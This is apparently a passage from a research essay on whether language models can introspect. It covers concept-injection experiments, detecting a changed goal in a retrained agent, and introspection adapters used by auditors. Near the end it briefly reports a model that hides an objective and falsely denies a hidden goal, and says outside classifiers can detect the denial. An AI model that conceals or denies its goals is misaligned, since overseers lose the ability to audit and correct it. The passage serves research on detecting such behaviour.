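At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the insertion from its own words. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

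The low false-alarm rate depended on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the model answered yes in 20% of trials with no insertion and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an insertion suggested that it had recognized the concept. An agent whose goal has changed usually wouldn't have been told what to look for either.

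Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the overwritten reference. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model apparently checked its reply against those earlier activations, so altering them changed its answer.

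*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested separately whether two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could notice an inserted concept and whether they could name it, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an insertion in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers, but named the concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an insertion when there was none, though this was tested in only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Correct guesses came later in the answer than wrong ones.

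Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. Some of the reports may reflect a general tendency to say yes. With an insertion at one layer, Qwen agreed in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as if it had hands, though it agreed more often that it detected an injected thought.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of inserted concepts in a smaller model, Gemma3-27B, to a two-stage circuit. Components called gates make the model answer "no" by default. Other components respond to a wide range of disturbances and suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. Before developers turned it into an assistant, the model could not tell insertions from ordinary trials and reported an insertion in about 40% of both. In the OLMo family, the ability appeared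 only when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on reversed pairs made the model claim an insertion more often when there was none. The detector is thus a product of training, and further training could remove it together with the old goal.

A disturbance to a model's activity can leave a trace that is very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activity at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the model's training, a simple outside classifier found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the model reached 89.6%. But the classifier could beat chance even in networks with random weights. Locating a disturbance may therefore require only that the model learn to read an obvious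 signal, without any wider access to its own workings.

### From a disturbance to a changed goal

Insertion also gives a model a better chance of noticing the change than training does. Lindsey added the vector partway through the conversation, so the model had already processed earlier text normally, and its weights still determined what normal activity looked like. Fine-tuning changes the weights and affects processing from the first word, so a retrained robot has no unaltered activity to compare with. Bozoukov and colleagues' finding that one constant vector can imitate fine-tuning makes the two look more alike, but the insertion experiments did not test whether a model can detect a vector that has been present from the start.

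*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asks a model five questions about a disturbance: whether its computation changed, how sure it is, where the change occurred, what kind of thing changed, and what the change removed. The last question is closest to the one an agent must answer to notice that its goal has changed. To recognize that it used to fetch blue crates, the robot has to know something about its old goal, and the training may have removed that knowledge.

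Sensing a disturbance, describing a behaviour and recognizing a changed goal are therefore different things. A robot could report an odd pattern in its activity without detecting that the pattern involved crates. It could also describe accurately how it empties aisle 4 but mistake this for its original job. To recognize the change, it has to compare its present behaviour with an earlier standard and work out that a different goal explains the difference better than other causes, such as a worn gripper. The model that admitted 16 habits without naming its objective failed at that last step.

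A model may also recognize a goal and deny having it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that outside classifiers could often detect when a model falsely denied a hidden goal.

### Whether an add-on's report is the agent's own

If the warehouse robot describes its new behaviour only with an introspection adapter attached, it is debatable whether the robot has noticed anything. Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In a 14-billion-parameter model, adding a single vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, and a single vector is probably too small to contain the descriptions itself. But they do not claim that this is introspection in the strict sense, meaning access to facts about oneself that the training data alone would not reveal.

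The auditors may deserve the credit instead. The adapter learned from hundreds of labelled examples what sort of behaviour to report, and it reports behaviours of that sort even when there are none to find. The presence of the information inside the model doesn't show that the model noticed it. The same information was available to Yoshida and colleagues' outside classifier, and nobody would describe that classifier's output as the model noticing something about itself.

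Lindsey's definition of introspection would exclude much of what a robot could usefully do. It requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the internal state it describes, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also represent the state to itself before reporting it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same four criteria. A robot that found red crates in its own delivery log would have noticed that its behaviour had changed, but it would not be introspecting by this standard.

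For a working agent, where the adapter's report goes seems more important. If engineers attach the adapter to a copy of the controller in a laboratory, read its answer and then detach it, only the engineers have noticed the change, because the robot's observation history contains nothing new. If the adapter instead runs in the robot every morning and its answer goes into the log that the controller reads before the first trip, the robot can stop and ask for instructions. In Boult and colleagues' terms, the adapter has given the agent a new way to enter a state that counts as registering novelty. The agent would be relying on a part that someone else designed and fitted, as it does whenever it uses its camera. The engineer who retrains the controller would have to leave the adapter unchanged.
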